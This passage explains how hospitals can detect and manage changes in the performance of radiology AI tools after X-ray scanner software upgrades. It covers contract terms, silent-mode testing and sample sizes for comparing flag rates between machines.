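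The X-ray supplier knows what it changed but may not know which AI tools receive the images. The hospital is usually the only party that knows both. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to be particularly vigilant after any change to scanners or image-processing software, and to ask AI suppliers whether they retest their products after such changes. It also suggests asking who is responsible for producing surveillance data when several vendors are involved. The guidance gives no general answer, so hospitals have to settle this in their contracts.

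A workable contract would require the X-ray supplier to announce upgrades in advance and the AI company to say whether it has tested its AI with the new version. If it hasn't, the hospital could upgrade one machine first and run the AI on that machine's images in silent mode.

A hospital could detect a large change quickly, without any confirmed diagnoses. If the AI normally flags 10% of patients but flags 30% on the upgraded machine, comparing 100 patients from each machine would reveal the difference about 95% of the time. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 patients from each machine for an 80% chance of success. The hospital would still need the AI company to set a new threshold, which would require confirmed cases from the new software.

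A clinic with only one machine has nothing to compare it with on the same day. It could compare patients from before and after the upgrade, if the mix of patients stayed the same, or wait for results from a larger hospital with the same machine and AI.
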